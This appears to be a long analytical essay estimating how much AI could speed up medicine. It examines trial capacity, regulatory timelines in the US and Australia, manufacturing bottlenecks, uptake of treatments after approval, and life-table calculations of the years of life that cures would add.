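The faster speedups also require enough volunteers. About 1.16 million people joined the industry's Phase 3 trials completed in 2016–2019, according to Brøgger-Mikkelsen and colleagues, or roughly 290,000 a year. Ten times as many trials of the same size would need 2.9 million people a year. That is a tiny share of the people with common diseases, since about 1.3 billion have high blood pressure alone. The trials might also be smaller if the drugs were more effective. Testing ten drugs that each halve a risk takes about 880 outcomes in total, while testing a single drug that cuts it by 20% takes 844.

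Rare diseases are different, because people in one trial can seldom join another. Suppose 5,000 people in the world have a disease and 1,000 of them are eligible, willing and close enough to a hospital that runs trials. Ten trials of 100 patients would occupy all 1,000. If AI produced 100 promising candidates, the last ten would have to wait for nine earlier rounds of trials to finish. Trials for common cancers could also run short of patients as researchers divide these cancers into ever smaller genetic types. Cancer already accounts for 38% of new trials, according to IQVIA.

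Trials could run out of staff before they run out of patients. Nurses and doctors have to examine each volunteer, and Phase 3 trials in 2016–2021 planned 37% more visits per person than those in the previous five years, according to CenterWatch. But an earlier study found that 22% of trial sites enrolled nobody, so AI could free some staff time by choosing sites more likely to enroll patients.

Investigators can also test several drugs against one control group. Testing ten drugs in separate trials, each with 500 people on the drug and 500 on placebo, takes 10,000 people, while a single trial with a shared placebo group of 500 takes 5,500. Britain's RECOVERY trial used this design for COVID treatments and relied partly on routine hospital records to reduce the work for staff. Within about three months it had enrolled more than 11,000 patients at 175 hospitals and shown that dexamethasone,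 a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial required no new technology, but it depended on a national health service that asked its hospitals to take part.

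## Estimating the time taken by regulators

When people blame regulators for slow drug development, they may mean the permission a company needs before it tests a drug in people, the evidence it has to collect, or the review of its finished application. Collecting the evidence takes by far the longest and accounts for most of the years spent in trials.

| Step | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
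| Permission to start human tests | 30 days, with about a year of preparation before and up to 13 months of local approvals after | Australia: under 70 days from final trial plan to start |
| Evidence for approval | Most of the 7.5 years in trials | Broadly similar in Europe; China has approved some drugs on earlier signs of benefit |
| Review of the application | 9.9 months | Usually over a year in the EU; a target of 200 working days in China |

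If the FDA approved every drug on the day the application arrived, it would cut 9.9 months from the usual 12 to 15 years, so drugs would reach patients only 1.06 to 1.07 times as fast.

### Permission to start human trials

A company that wants to test a new drug in Americans sends the FDA an application that describes how it made the drug, what the drug did in animals and how the trial will work. The trial can begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The longer delays come before and after those 30 days. The US health department's plan *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) reports that companies take an average of 380 days from asking for an advance meeting with the FDA to submitting the application. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, gives a figure of 220 days for China. After the FDA has finished, ethics committees and contract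 negotiations with hospitals can add up to 13 months.

The FDA causes only some of the 380 days, since companies spend much of that time making the drug and testing it in animals, which they would have to do anyway. But HHS admits the FDA has not clearly explained what it needs before a first trial, so companies do extra work because they fear a refusal. Some submit more than six months of data on whether the drug stays stable in storage, although the FDA recommends only enough to cover the trial. The FDA believes companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only what is necessary.

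AI could write the application in hours, but people already write it in a few weeks, according to *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) by IFP, a think tank that campaigns for faster trials. The experiments needed for the application take much longer. For a new cell therapy, a company can spend six months to a year developing and validating a single test of the product's strength.

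### Australia's notification scheme

In Australia, a company sends its plans for a trial to an ethics committee with scientific expertise and notifies the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). The TGA does not evaluate any trial data at that point, according to its *Clinical trial notification (CTN) scheme*, though it can inspect a trial and stop it. The committee reviews the science and ethics together and can meet the company every week. Hospitals use a standard contract, and drugs for first trials are exempt from the manufacturing standards that apply to commercial products.

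IFP estimates that a company takes 26.5 months to go from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose in the United States, and 19 months in Australia. This stage is 1.4x faster in Australia mostly because manufacturing requirements are lighter there. Little public data exists, so IFP relied heavily on interviews with executives and investors, who would benefit from looser American rules. If the estimate is right, the Australian system would cut a 13-year lag by 7.5 months, or about 5%.

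The evidence on safety is weaker. IFP points out that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference in safety, but it does not describe a study that compared similar trials in the two countries. Serious harm is so rare in first trials that even if the rate doubled, the change could be hard to notice. But advance review does not prevent every disaster. The two best-known Phase 1 trials that went badly wrong had been authorised by British and French regulators. Six men suffered organ failure in the London trial in 2006, and one man died in the Rennes trial in 2016.

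Australia also has a stricter route for some products, in which the regulator reviews the trial in advance. Mallesons' *Navigating Australia's clinical trial landscape* explains that this review is more likely for products that are novel, complex or uncertain, and mandatory for certain high-risk biological products. The most original treatments that AI invents might therefore not qualify for the faster route.

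### What the United States changed in 2025 and 2026

American officials have begun to copy parts of the Australian system. In a pilot programme, universities and other outside institutions will help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA will comment on each part as it is ready. The 30-day review will stay (Wicks, *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, 2026). The FDA hopes to save more time by having ethics committees and hospitals do their work during the review instead of after it. *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) warns that working with an outside institution could lengthen the preparation. The pilot has no results yet, because the first applications will arrive in 2027 (BioCentury, *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot*, 2026).

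The FDA is also asking for fewer animal tests. It issued draft guidance on antibodies in December 2025, on alternatives to animal tests in March 2026 and on certain cancer drugs in May. These drafts could spare companies some animal studies, but the agency still has to finalise them. A broader plan to accept validated non-animal methods before the first human trials could take years to put into effect, according to BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026).

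Priority vouchers have produced the clearest measured result. In June 2025 the FDA announced that it would review selected drugs in one to two months instead of 10 to 12. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and 12 have been approved, several at least eight months sooner than they would have been otherwise. They include enlicitide, the first cholesterol pill of its kind. But the FDA has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner left in May 2026. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, though the health department says the programme is continuing.

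Critics worried that the government was favouring companies that had agreed to its demands, such as lower prices. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new drugs office, called the one- to two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry meeting.

If every drug got both the 7.5-month saving from an Australian-style start and the 8-month saving from a voucher, a 13-year lag would shrink by 15.5 months, a speedup of 1.11x. If AI had already cut the lag to six years by shortening the other stages, the same 15.5 months would give a speedup of 1.27x.

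Treatments made for one person need a different route to approval because no company can test them in a large trial. In early 2025, American doctors treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy designed for KJ's mutation. The team developed it in six months, according to OpenAI, and the FDA gave permission in about a week. That November, the agency's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway, under which a company could get approval after treating several patients successfully, even if each had a different mutation. The FDA published draft guidance in February 2026. IFP reports that the scientists who developed KJ's therapy have warned that they cannot easily repeat the work for many patients, because the manufacturing requirements suit mass-produced drugs.

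### How the demand for evidence sets the pace

The effort to have bone density accepted as an endpoint in osteoporosis trials took 12 years, about 14 times as long as the FDA's average review of a new drug. A trial that measures bone density instead of fractures might take two years rather than three to five.

Teslo attributes the delay to institutions rather than the science. Once the FDA accepted the endpoint, any company could use it, even one that had paid nothing towards the work, so no company had much reason to fund it. By 2020 the researchers had published an analysis of more than 90,000 patients from 23 trials, but the official process continued for years afterwards.

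The FDA's refusal to approve ivonescimab in November 2026 shows how the demand for evidence can delay a single drug. Ivonescimab is a lung cancer antibody that Summit Therapeutics licensed from the Chinese company Akeso. Summit tested it in patients whose cancer had a particular mutation and had grown despite earlier treatment. *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* (Gardner, 2026) reports that adding the drug to chemotherapy extended the time before the cancer progressed or the patient died by more than two months. The FDA also wanted proof that patients lived longer. It had told Summit so in advance, according to an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (2026).

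Patients on ivonescimab died at a rate about 21% lower than the others, but the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A drug with no effect would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, slightly more than 5% of the time. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial needs about 756 deaths to have a 90% chance of detecting a benefit of that size, and this one enrolled only 438 people.

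Summit also offered a later analysis with longer follow-up. Leighl, a cancer specialist, believes the survival benefit is real and considers the later data stronger (*Dr Leighl on HARMONi Survival Data and the FDA's Decision on Ivonescimab*, 2026). The FDA has good reason to be cautious about unplanned analyses, because a company that keeps checking its data has more chances to find a lucky result. But longer follow-up can also reveal a real benefit. *Akeso, Summit cancer drug confirms lung cancer survival benefit* (Gardner, 2026) reports that a separate trial found in September that patients on ivonescimab lived longer than those on Keytruda, a leading cancer drug. That trial involved a different group of lung cancer patients, so it supports the drug in general but doesn't prove that it works for this use.

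The FDA would presumably still have refused the application even if it had reviewed it in a day. China approved ivonescimab for similar patients in 2024, on evidence that it delayed progression. If the drug extends life, Chinese patients gained years of access because their regulator accepted an earlier sign of benefit. Otherwise, American patients have avoided an expensive drug with side effects.

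### The cost of delay and the cost of error

The COVID vaccines show how many deaths a slow review can cause. Pfizer applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November 2020, and the FDA granted it three weeks later. Government researchers estimated that vaccination prevented 235,000 deaths among American adults by the end of September 2021. If the vaccines had gone through an ordinary 9.9-month review, vaccination would have started in mid-September 2021, and nearly all of those people would have died. Even the three-week review may have led to some deaths. Vaccination prevented an average of about 16,000 deaths every three weeks over the period, but doses were scarce at first, so starting three weeks earlier would probably have saved fewer people than that.

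The painkiller Vioxx shows the opposite danger. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month review. Its main advantage over older painkillers was that it was gentler on the stomach, but it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, so its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, told the US Senate that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and cardiac deaths, and that 30% to 40% of those affected had died. Those estimates put the number of deaths at about 26,000 to 56,000.

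A longer review would not necessarily have prevented those deaths. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug, the extra risk became apparent only after about 18 months of use. To prevent them, the FDA would have needed longer or larger trials before approval, or a quicker response to the warning signs afterwards.

The FDA is now willing to accept less evidence of benefit for many drugs. It has traditionally expected two large trials, but under a revised draft guidance from 2026, one can be enough if other evidence supports it. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, so dropping one may reduce the cost and the number of patients needed more than it reduces the time taken.

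The risk of relying on one trial depends on how good the drugs are. Suppose that a trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of making a useless one look beneficial:

| Tested drugs that work | Trials required | Working drugs wrongly rejected | Approved drugs that are useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 10% | 2 | 19% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 10% | 2.7% |
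| 50% | 2 | 19% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% | 0.7% |

If AI made 80% of the drugs in these trials effective, the FDA could require only one trial, and the share of approved drugs that were useless would be no larger than if it required two trials and only 10% of the drugs worked. If AI instead produced many weak candidates, relying on one trial would be much riskier. Before relaxing its standards, the FDA would therefore need evidence from trials that AI had improved the drugs. The table also leaves out rare harms, which one trial is less likely to detect than two, however well the drug works.

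### Coping with many more applications

Review takes up a small share of the lag only while the FDA can keep up with applications. Suppose it can review 60 major applications a year, and AI raises the number it receives to 120. The backlog would grow by 60 a year. After five years it would reach 300, and a company applying then would have to wait five years before its review began.

Demand would rise first for permission to start trials, because most drugs never reach an application for approval. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, who heads the agency's centre for biological products, says the advisory process before first trials already cannot meet demand at scale. Trials can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, so overstretched reviewers would have to examine each one less carefully or put more of them on hold.

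The agency is also short-staffed. In November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs and was still recovering from a mass departure the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

In 1992, when the FDA had a backlog of applications, Congress allowed it to charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which helped cut review times by more than 60%. A company now pays more than $4 million to have a major new application reviewed, so more applications would bring in more money, although new reviewers take time to train. Congress has to renew the fees in 2027 and could plan for a surge in applications then.

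AI could help reviewers too. The FDA began using it in reviews in May 2025, when one of its scientists said it could do in minutes some tasks that used to take three days. That is an anecdote about individual tasks, and reviewers still have to check the results and decide whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. But reading and checking applications is mental work, which AI can speed up far more easily than a trial.

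The FDA could also stop asking for evidence it does not need. In their Petrie-Flom Center article, Epstein and Niazi propose that the agency state which uncertainty each major requirement is meant to resolve. For a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparisons can often resolve the uncertainty without another trial of how well the drug works in patients. Their rule would save the most time on copies and familiar kinds of drug, and the least on the new kinds that optimists expect AI to invent, because those would still need full trials.

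## Estimating the time to make treatments and get them to patients

An approved drug saves lives only after a factory makes it, somebody pays for it and patients take it. Amodei expects this part to go well because drugs "generally are successfully deployed and used" once developed, which he thinks is an unusually good record compared with technologies such as nuclear power. This is true of most important drugs given enough time, but his forecast covers only 5 to 10 years, and some treatments have taken 20 years to reach half of the people who need them.

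### Making enough of a treatment

Most pills contain small molecules, which factories make by ordinary chemistry. The active ingredient can cost pennies, Dattani and Trefethen say in *Artificial intelligence is transforming how we discover and develop new medicines*, a podcast on where AI could speed up medicine. Jacob Trefethen, who works at a foundation that funds medical research, considers small-molecule manufacturing a solved problem.

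Antibodies are much harder to make. They are large proteins that living cells produce in tanks, and small changes in conditions can alter the product. Moving production of this kind of drug to another company can take 18 months and cost $10 million. Trefethen says manufacturers still can't get the cost below $10 per gram after 50 years of improvements. That is too expensive for governments to give West African children a protective antibody before each malaria season.

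CAR-T therapy uses the patient's own immune cells, so a factory must make a separate batch for every patient. When the first CAR-T treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer, reached American hospitals, there were far too few manufacturing slots. In one survey of hospitals, roughly a quarter of the patients on waiting lists died or entered a hospice before they got a slot.

Gene treatments designed for one person are slower still. The team that treated the baby KJ took six months. If 1,000 babies a year needed such a treatment and each one took a team six months, 500 teams would have to work all year.

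| Treatment | What limits output | Rough time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pills | Little, once a factory knows the chemical | Months in an existing factory |
| Antibodies | Tanks, sterile filling and experienced staff | 18 months in an existing factory, 3 to 5 years for a new one |
| Cell therapies | One batch per patient, clean rooms, trained staff | 2 to 4 years for a new site |
| Individually made gene treatments | Design, production and safety tests for each patient | No established industry yet |

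Companies can avoid some of this delay by building the factory while the drug is still in trials. An average Phase 3 trial and FDA review together take about 38 months, so a factory that takes four years to build would open 10 months after approval if construction began at the start of Phase 3. If AI cut the trial and review to one year, patients would wait three years after approval for the factory to open.

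The company could start building earlier, but most drugs fail. At recent success rates, half of the drugs that enter Phase 3 reach approval, and 14% of those that enter Phase 2 do. A company that always started building at Phase 2 would build about seven factories for every approved drug, though it could use some of the spares for other products. If AI raised success rates, building early would waste less money.

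The COVID vaccines show how fast production can grow when funding is plentiful. Moderna made fewer than 100,000 doses of all its experimental products in 2019 and shipped about 800 million doses of its COVID vaccine in 2021. Manufacturers worldwide produced about 11 billion doses of COVID vaccines that year. Governments had paid in advance, and companies hired existing factories instead of waiting for new ones.

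### The shortage of GLP-1 drugs

The GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite and blood sugar, had no such emergency programme. Novo Nordisk sells one of them, semaglutide, as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity. The FDA approved Ozempic in 2017 and Wegovy in June 2021. According to the FDA's *Declaratory Order* (2025), Wegovy went into shortage in March 2022 and Ozempic that August, and both shortages lasted until February 2025. Patients in the United States, the richest drug market in the world, therefore faced shortages for almost three years. Eli Lilly's competing drugs, Zepbound and Mounjaro, were also in shortage until December 2024 (Associated Press, 2025).

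Pharmaceutical Technology attributes the shortages mainly to limited supply-chain capacity and unprecedented demand. The FDA noted that semaglutide tablets were not in shortage. A patient on the common 14 mg daily tablet takes almost 100 times as much of the drug each week as a patient who injects 1 mg. Far fewer people took the tablets, but their availability suggests that filling sterile injection pens limited supply more than making the drug did.

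New factories came too late to end the shortage. In June 2024 Novo Nordisk announced a $4.1 billion plant in North Carolina that it expected to finish between 2027 and 2029. It also paid $11 billion for three existing plants, which gave it more capacity sooner. With better forecasts of demand, which AI might provide, the company might have started building years earlier.

The world as a whole is much further from having enough GLP-1 drugs. WHO (2025) links obesity to 3.7 million deaths in 2024. It expects that by 2030 the drugs will reach fewer than 10% of the people who could benefit, even if production grows rapidly. The projected supply would cover about 100 million people, according to Nutrition Insight's *Reboot the system*. That is about a tenth of the people who have obesity now, but only 5% of the two billion WHO expects to have it by 2030.

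Pills could remove much of the manufacturing limit. Kansteiner (2026), in *The Oral GLP-1 Tracker*, reports that the market began to move towards pills after the launch of a Wegovy pill and Lilly's Foundayo. Foundayo is a small molecule, so factories can make it by ordinary chemistry, and because it is a pill, it needs no injection pens.

Price would still keep many people from taking GLP-1 drugs. More than a year after the shortage ended, almost one patient in five was still using cheaper versions mixed by pharmacies (Bilodeau, 2026, *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market*). Verma (2026), in *Why generic obesity drugs are unlikely to help those who need them*, expects drug companies to make access difficult in poorer countries even when cheaper copies exist. Lilly has announced a commitment to equal access to diabetes and obesity treatment worldwide (Woolcott, 2026, *Can Eli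 Lilly Close the GLP-1 Access Gap in LMICs?*).

### Whether the economy is too small

The founders of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, think the shortage of capacity goes well beyond drug factories. In *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that the main obstacle to radically better medicine is that the world economy is too small. They think people will live past 120 only with technologies such as microscopic devices that repair cells or ways to regrow whole tissues, which would need new industries to supply materials and precise manufacturing.

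One of their examples is the MRI scanner, which nobody could have mass-produced in 1925, even with unlimited spending on medical research. The scanner's magnets need liquid helium, and the plants and distribution networks to supply it did not exist until the middle of the century. The scanner also needs sensitive radio electronics, which were primitive until the 1940s, and it turns the signals into images with computers, which did not become affordable until the 1970s.

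The other example is penicillin. Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928, but it was hardly used outside laboratories until the 1940s, when wartime investment made it possible to grow the mould on a large scale. Engineers used methods they had learned from making explosives, aviation fuel and rubber.

The history of penicillin only partly supports them. Much of the delay came before anyone needed a factory, because Fleming could not purify the drug and scientists at Oxford did not show that it cured infected mice until 1940. The industrial stage was short. In March 1942, doctors used half of the American supply to treat one woman. By the Normandy landings in June 1944, manufacturers had more than two million doses ready. The MRI scanner also required new basic science, since physicists in 1925 had not yet discovered the magnetic effect it uses.

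If Barnett and colleagues are right, an AI that only does medical research will achieve much less than one that can also build factories, run them and do most other jobs. This is an argument for developing general AI quickly, which Mechanize would profit from. But their view also implies longer delays, because the new industries have to exist before the treatments that depend on them. Suppose a treatment needs an economy four times as large as today's. The economy would take 47 years to reach that size at 3% annual growth, and just over five years at 30%, which is faster than any large economy has ever grown. Researchers might still have to test the treatment after that.

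Their argument therefore implies that general AI matters more for radical life extension, but also that the benefit would come later, when fewer of the people now alive could receive it. The argument is much weaker for new pills, which existing factories could make.

### From approval to wide use

The delay after approval varies much more than the delay before it. The table compares three treatments that each save many lives. "Wide use" here means about half of the people who should get the treatment are getting it.

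| Treatment | First available | Wide use in the United States | Wide use in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination drugs for HIV | 1996 | 1 to 2 years | About 20 years |
| Pneumococcal vaccine for infants | 2000 | About 3 years | About 20 years |
| Statins for people with heart disease | 1987 | About 15 years | Not yet, after more than 25 years |

The HIV drugs spread quickly in rich countries because patients were dying and could see that the drugs worked. But in 2000 a year's treatment cost more than $10,000, and most people with HIV lived in Africa, where few could afford it. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination for $350 a year, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 of the more than four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed the drugs were taking them. Getting treatment to half of all people with HIV required large foreign aid programmes and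 took until about 2016.

Politics caused some of the delay. South Africa's president doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government was slow to provide the drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that this delay led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

The pneumococcal vaccine protects children against a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. By 2003, about two-thirds of young American children had received at least three doses, but poor countries did not begin introducing it widely until around 2010. The original version lacked strains common in Africa and South Asia, and companies had little reason to develop one for families who couldn't pay. Works in Progress' *Cure all diseases* describes how donors responded in 2009 by promising to buy suitable vaccines at a set price if companies developed them. The new vaccines reached poor children much faster than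 usual and have saved an estimated 700,000 of them, but worldwide coverage still did not reach half until about 2021.

Statins, which lower cholesterol, have spread most slowly. A large trial showed in 1994 that they prevent deaths, but in 2002–2003 only about half of Americans with heart disease or a similar condition were taking one. In surveys of 41 low- and middle-income countries, mostly conducted in the 2010s, only about 22% of such patients were. By then statins were off patent and cheap, but patients need a diagnosis and repeat prescriptions, and they have to keep taking a pill that doesn't make them feel any better.

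Slow uptake greatly reduces the value of faster development. Suppose AI cuts the time from the start of work to approval from 13 years to five. If uptake then takes one year, the total time to wide use falls from 14 years to six, a speedup of 2.3x. If uptake takes 20 years, the total falls from 33 years to 25, a speedup of only 1.3x.

Poor countries can sometimes get new treatments to patients quickly. Pills that cure hepatitis C, a liver infection, went on sale in the United States in late 2013 at $84,000 per course. Egypt, where probably more than 10% of people carried the virus, negotiated a much lower price and then made its own copies. In 2018 and 2019 it screened about 50 million people in seven months, and it has since brought infections close to zero. Trefethen points out that many American prisoners with hepatitis C still go untreated because prisons have not budgeted for the drugs.

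### Deaths that existing medicine could prevent

Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year, although a very cheap drug cures it. Trefethen gives the example of a child in rural Tanzania who lives too far from a clinic to get the drug in time, or whose family buys a fake.

The most useful estimate of the total comes from a commission of the journal *The Lancet Global Health*. In 2018 it estimated that good health care could have prevented 8.6 million deaths in low- and middle-income countries in 2016, or about 15% of all deaths worldwide that year. The commission compared death rates from treatable conditions in these countries with those in countries that have the best health care. The estimate excludes deaths that public health measures, such as tobacco control, could have prevented.

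Existing medicine could therefore prevent almost as many deaths as a perfect cure for ischaemic heart disease, which kills 9.5 million people a year. The two figures overlap, because doctors could already prevent many deaths from heart disease. But the estimate assumes that every country has excellent health care, which no country could create in a year or two.

Medicines alone would not prevent all these deaths either. Only 3.6 million of the 8.6 million people died without getting care. The other 5 million got care that was too poor to save them. A clinic might have had the right drug but given it too late, or missed the diagnosis.

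### Lives saved by the COVID vaccines

The COVID vaccines reached more people in their first year than any other new medical product, so they are the best evidence of what fast delivery can achieve. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in that year, or 14.4 million based on officially recorded COVID deaths. In 2025 John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues put the number at 2.5 million (range 1.4 to 4 million), even though their estimate covered almost four years.

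The estimates differ so much because nobody can observe what would have happened without the vaccines. The assumed death rate among infected people makes a particularly large difference. Suppose that a billion older people would have caught the virus for the first time, and that vaccination cut their risk of death by 75%. The vaccines then saved 7.5 million lives if the virus kills 1% of unvaccinated people in this group, but only 2.25 million if it kills 0.3%.

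The Imperial group based its higher figure on excess deaths, the number above what would be normal for the time of year. In many poor countries these far exceeded the official count of COVID deaths. The group also modelled how vaccines slowed the spread of the virus, and assumed that people would have behaved the same way without them. But many people would probably have taken more precautions and some governments would have brought back lockdowns, so the Imperial figure is probably too high. Ioannidis's group assumed lower death rates and weaker protection, and gave little weight to the effect on spread, which could make its figure too low. A forecaster who uses the COVID vaccines as a precedent should therefore give a range rather than quote 20 million as a fact.

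People also died because vaccine supply was unequal. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received a dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. The Imperial group estimated that about 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its population by then. Another group estimated that fuller sharing of vaccines could have prevented 1.3 million deaths. Giving 40% of the world two doses each would have taken about 6.3 billion doses. Manufacturers made 11 billion in 2021, but rich countries had bought most of the early supply and some poor countries struggled to distribute what they received.

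### What AI could speed up

Dattani and Trefethen discuss ten obstacles to curing disease: finding a drug, laboratory and animal models, evidence that the drug works in people, biomarkers, safety, manufacturing, delivery, financial incentives, public trust and ambition. Trefethen is more optimistic than most scientists about what AI could do for discovery, but he thinks the obstacles in manufacturing, delivery and incentives will remain even with hundreds of millions of AI scientists. He expects AI to recommend many reforms that people already know about but have not carried out.

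Weak financial incentives can keep a treatment from being tested. Some people wonder whether lithium orotate, a cheap supplement, could help prevent Alzheimer's disease. A Phase 3 trial could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no company would pay for it, because anyone could then sell the supplement. An AI might identify the most promising supplement to test, but somebody would still have to fund the trial.

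Trefethen also thinks complicated treatments will need economic growth, because somebody has to pay for the staff and machines even if nobody makes a profit. Americans spend about $12,000 per person on health care each year, and Nigerians spend about $90. A $1,000 treatment would cost as much as the average Nigerian spends on health care in 11 years.

Some care also has to be given in person by someone with training. Saloni Dattani, the other presenter, once had vertigo caused by loose crystals in the inner ear. She found instructions online for head movements to put the crystals back, but trying them herself made her feel worse, and a nurse had to do them for her. An AI could have given her better instructions, but she would probably still have needed the nurse.

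AI can help more directly where the problem is a lack of information. It could forecast demand for a drug, spot faults in a factory, or help a clinic choose the right antivenom for a snakebite. Dattani also suggests better maps of roads and clinics in poor countries, so that health workers know where to take medicines. Trefethen thinks chatbots have probably already improved the medical information people get, because for many the alternative was to ask a friend. He considers trust the biggest unknown, since AI could also spread false information that puts people off vaccines.

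High blood pressure may be the best opportunity, because the drugs are cheap and almost half of the people with the condition are undiagnosed. About 20% of everyone with high blood pressure has it under control, compared with roughly 36% of those who know they have it. If AI helped to diagnose everyone else, and they controlled it at the same rate, the overall share would rise to about 36%.

WHO has estimated that raising the share of people with hypertension whose blood pressure is under control to 50% could prevent 76 million deaths between 2023 and 2050, or about 2.8 million a year. Reaching 36% would achieve about half of that increase, so it might prevent very roughly 1.5 million deaths a year without any new drugs. But someone would still have to measure people's blood pressure and supply the pills, and patients would have to take them for life.

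## Estimating how many years of life a cure adds

If a drug prevents a patient's heart attack, the number of years she gains depends on how soon she dies of something else. At 82, she may already have early dementia or an undiagnosed cancer, which demographers call competing causes of death. Most people in rich countries die old, so curing any one disease adds surprisingly little to the average lifespan.

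### Removing a cause from a life table

Demographers estimate the gain with a life table, which follows 100,000 hypothetical newborns and applies a real population's death rates to them at each age. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) uses American death rates for 2024. Of the 100,000 newborns, 84,133 reach 65, 58,997 reach 80 and 43,776 reach 85. Adding up the years the group lives and dividing by 100,000 gives a life expectancy of 79.0 years. This figure is not a forecast, because it assumes that death rates stay at their 2024 levels.

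To estimate the effect of curing a disease, demographers remove the deaths it causes at each age from a life table and follow the people spared through the later ages. Suppose heart disease causes a quarter of deaths between 80 and 85. In the 2024 table, 15,221 people die between those ages, so about 3,800 of those deaths would be from heart disease. If heart disease disappeared, only about 3,400 more people would reach 85, because the other 400 would die of something else first. Two-thirds of those who reached 85 would die of other causes before 95.

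*United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013) covers deaths at all ages. Americans had a 31% chance of dying of heart disease and a 22% chance of dying of cancer, but eliminating heart disease would have added almost 4 years to life expectancy, and eliminating cancer a little over 3. Dividing each gain by the share of people who die of the disease gives about 13 years for each heart disease death prevented and about 14 for each cancer death.

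The gain also depends on how broadly one defines the disease. *Association of Major Chronic Noncommunicable Diseases and Life Expectancy in China, 2019* puts the gain from eliminating all cardiovascular disease, which includes stroke, at 8.13 years. It puts the gain at 2.68 years for cancer, 0.88 for respiratory disease and 0.24 for diabetes.

The number of years a cure adds also depends on the other causes of death. In Japan, the gain in men's life expectancy from eliminating cancer rose from 2.02 years in 1965 to 3.84 in 1995, according to *Analysis of Sex, Age and Disease Factors Contributing to Prolonged Life Expectancy*. In 1965, stroke caused more deaths than cancer. As fewer people died of stroke, more lived long enough to get cancer, so a cure for cancer would have added more years.

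These calculations assume that the people a cure saves are as healthy as others their age, which is often too optimistic. Someone who would have died of a heart attack is more likely than average to smoke or have diabetes, and so to die early of something else.

### The Gompertz rule

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adults' death rates rise exponentially with age. In rich countries they now double with about every eight years of age. In the table by Arias and colleagues, about 1% of people in their early sixties die each year, compared with 6% of people in their early eighties, a doubling every 7.9 years.

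This pattern gives a quick way to estimate the benefit of any treatment that cuts death rates. If medicine halved the death rate at every age, a 70-year-old would have the risk that a 62-year-old has now, and a 78-year-old would have the risk of a 70-year-old. Everyone would reach each level of risk eight years later and would therefore live about eight years longer. Halving death rates again would add another eight years. In general:

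Gain in years = 8 × log2(1 ÷ remaining share of mortality)

The logarithm is the number of times death rates have halved. A 20% cut leaves death rates at 0.8 of their original level. The base-2 logarithm of 1/0.8 is 0.32, and multiplying that by eight gives 2.6 years.

| Cut in death rates at every age | Years gained |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 8 |
| 82% | 20 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 95% | 35 |
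| 99% | 53 |
| 99.8% | About 71 |

The rule gives 4.3 years for eliminating heart disease and 2.9 for cancer, close to the published figures. It is slightly too high for heart disease, which kills more of the very old, and slightly too low for cancer, which kills more people in middle age. It works less well for younger people, because American death rates take about 12 years to double between ages 40 and 50, and deaths in childhood do not follow the pattern at all. For very large cuts in death rates, the rule also depends on those rates continuing to double well past age 100, and demographers disagree about whether they level off at about 105.

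Curing several diseases adds more years of life than the sum of the gains from curing each one alone. Eliminating both heart disease and cancer would remove 53% of deaths and add 8.7 years by the rule, while the separate gains sum to 7.2. The difference comes from people who would have survived one disease only to die of the other. Similarly, cutting deaths by 95% instead of 90% adds eight years, as much as the first 50% cut. A forecaster who expects AI to cure several major diseases should therefore predict a gain of perhaps 10 years, and only someone who expects it to cure nearly all of them should predict 30.

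Raising American life expectancy by 71 years, from 79 to 150, would require death rates at every age to fall to about 1/470 of their present level. Injuries alone cause about 8% of deaths worldwide. If injuries were the only remaining cause of death, the rule would give a gain of about 29 years, for a life expectancy of about 108.

### What slowing or reversing ageing would do

Lifespans of 150 therefore require treatments that slow the rise in people's risk of death, or that return people to an earlier point on the curve. Suppose a drug halves the speed of ageing in a 30-year-old who would otherwise have 50 years left. She would have about 85 years left and live to about 115. Her remaining time doesn't quite double, because she faces the dangers of each biological age for twice as long. To live to 150, she would need to age at less than a third of the normal speed from 30 onwards.

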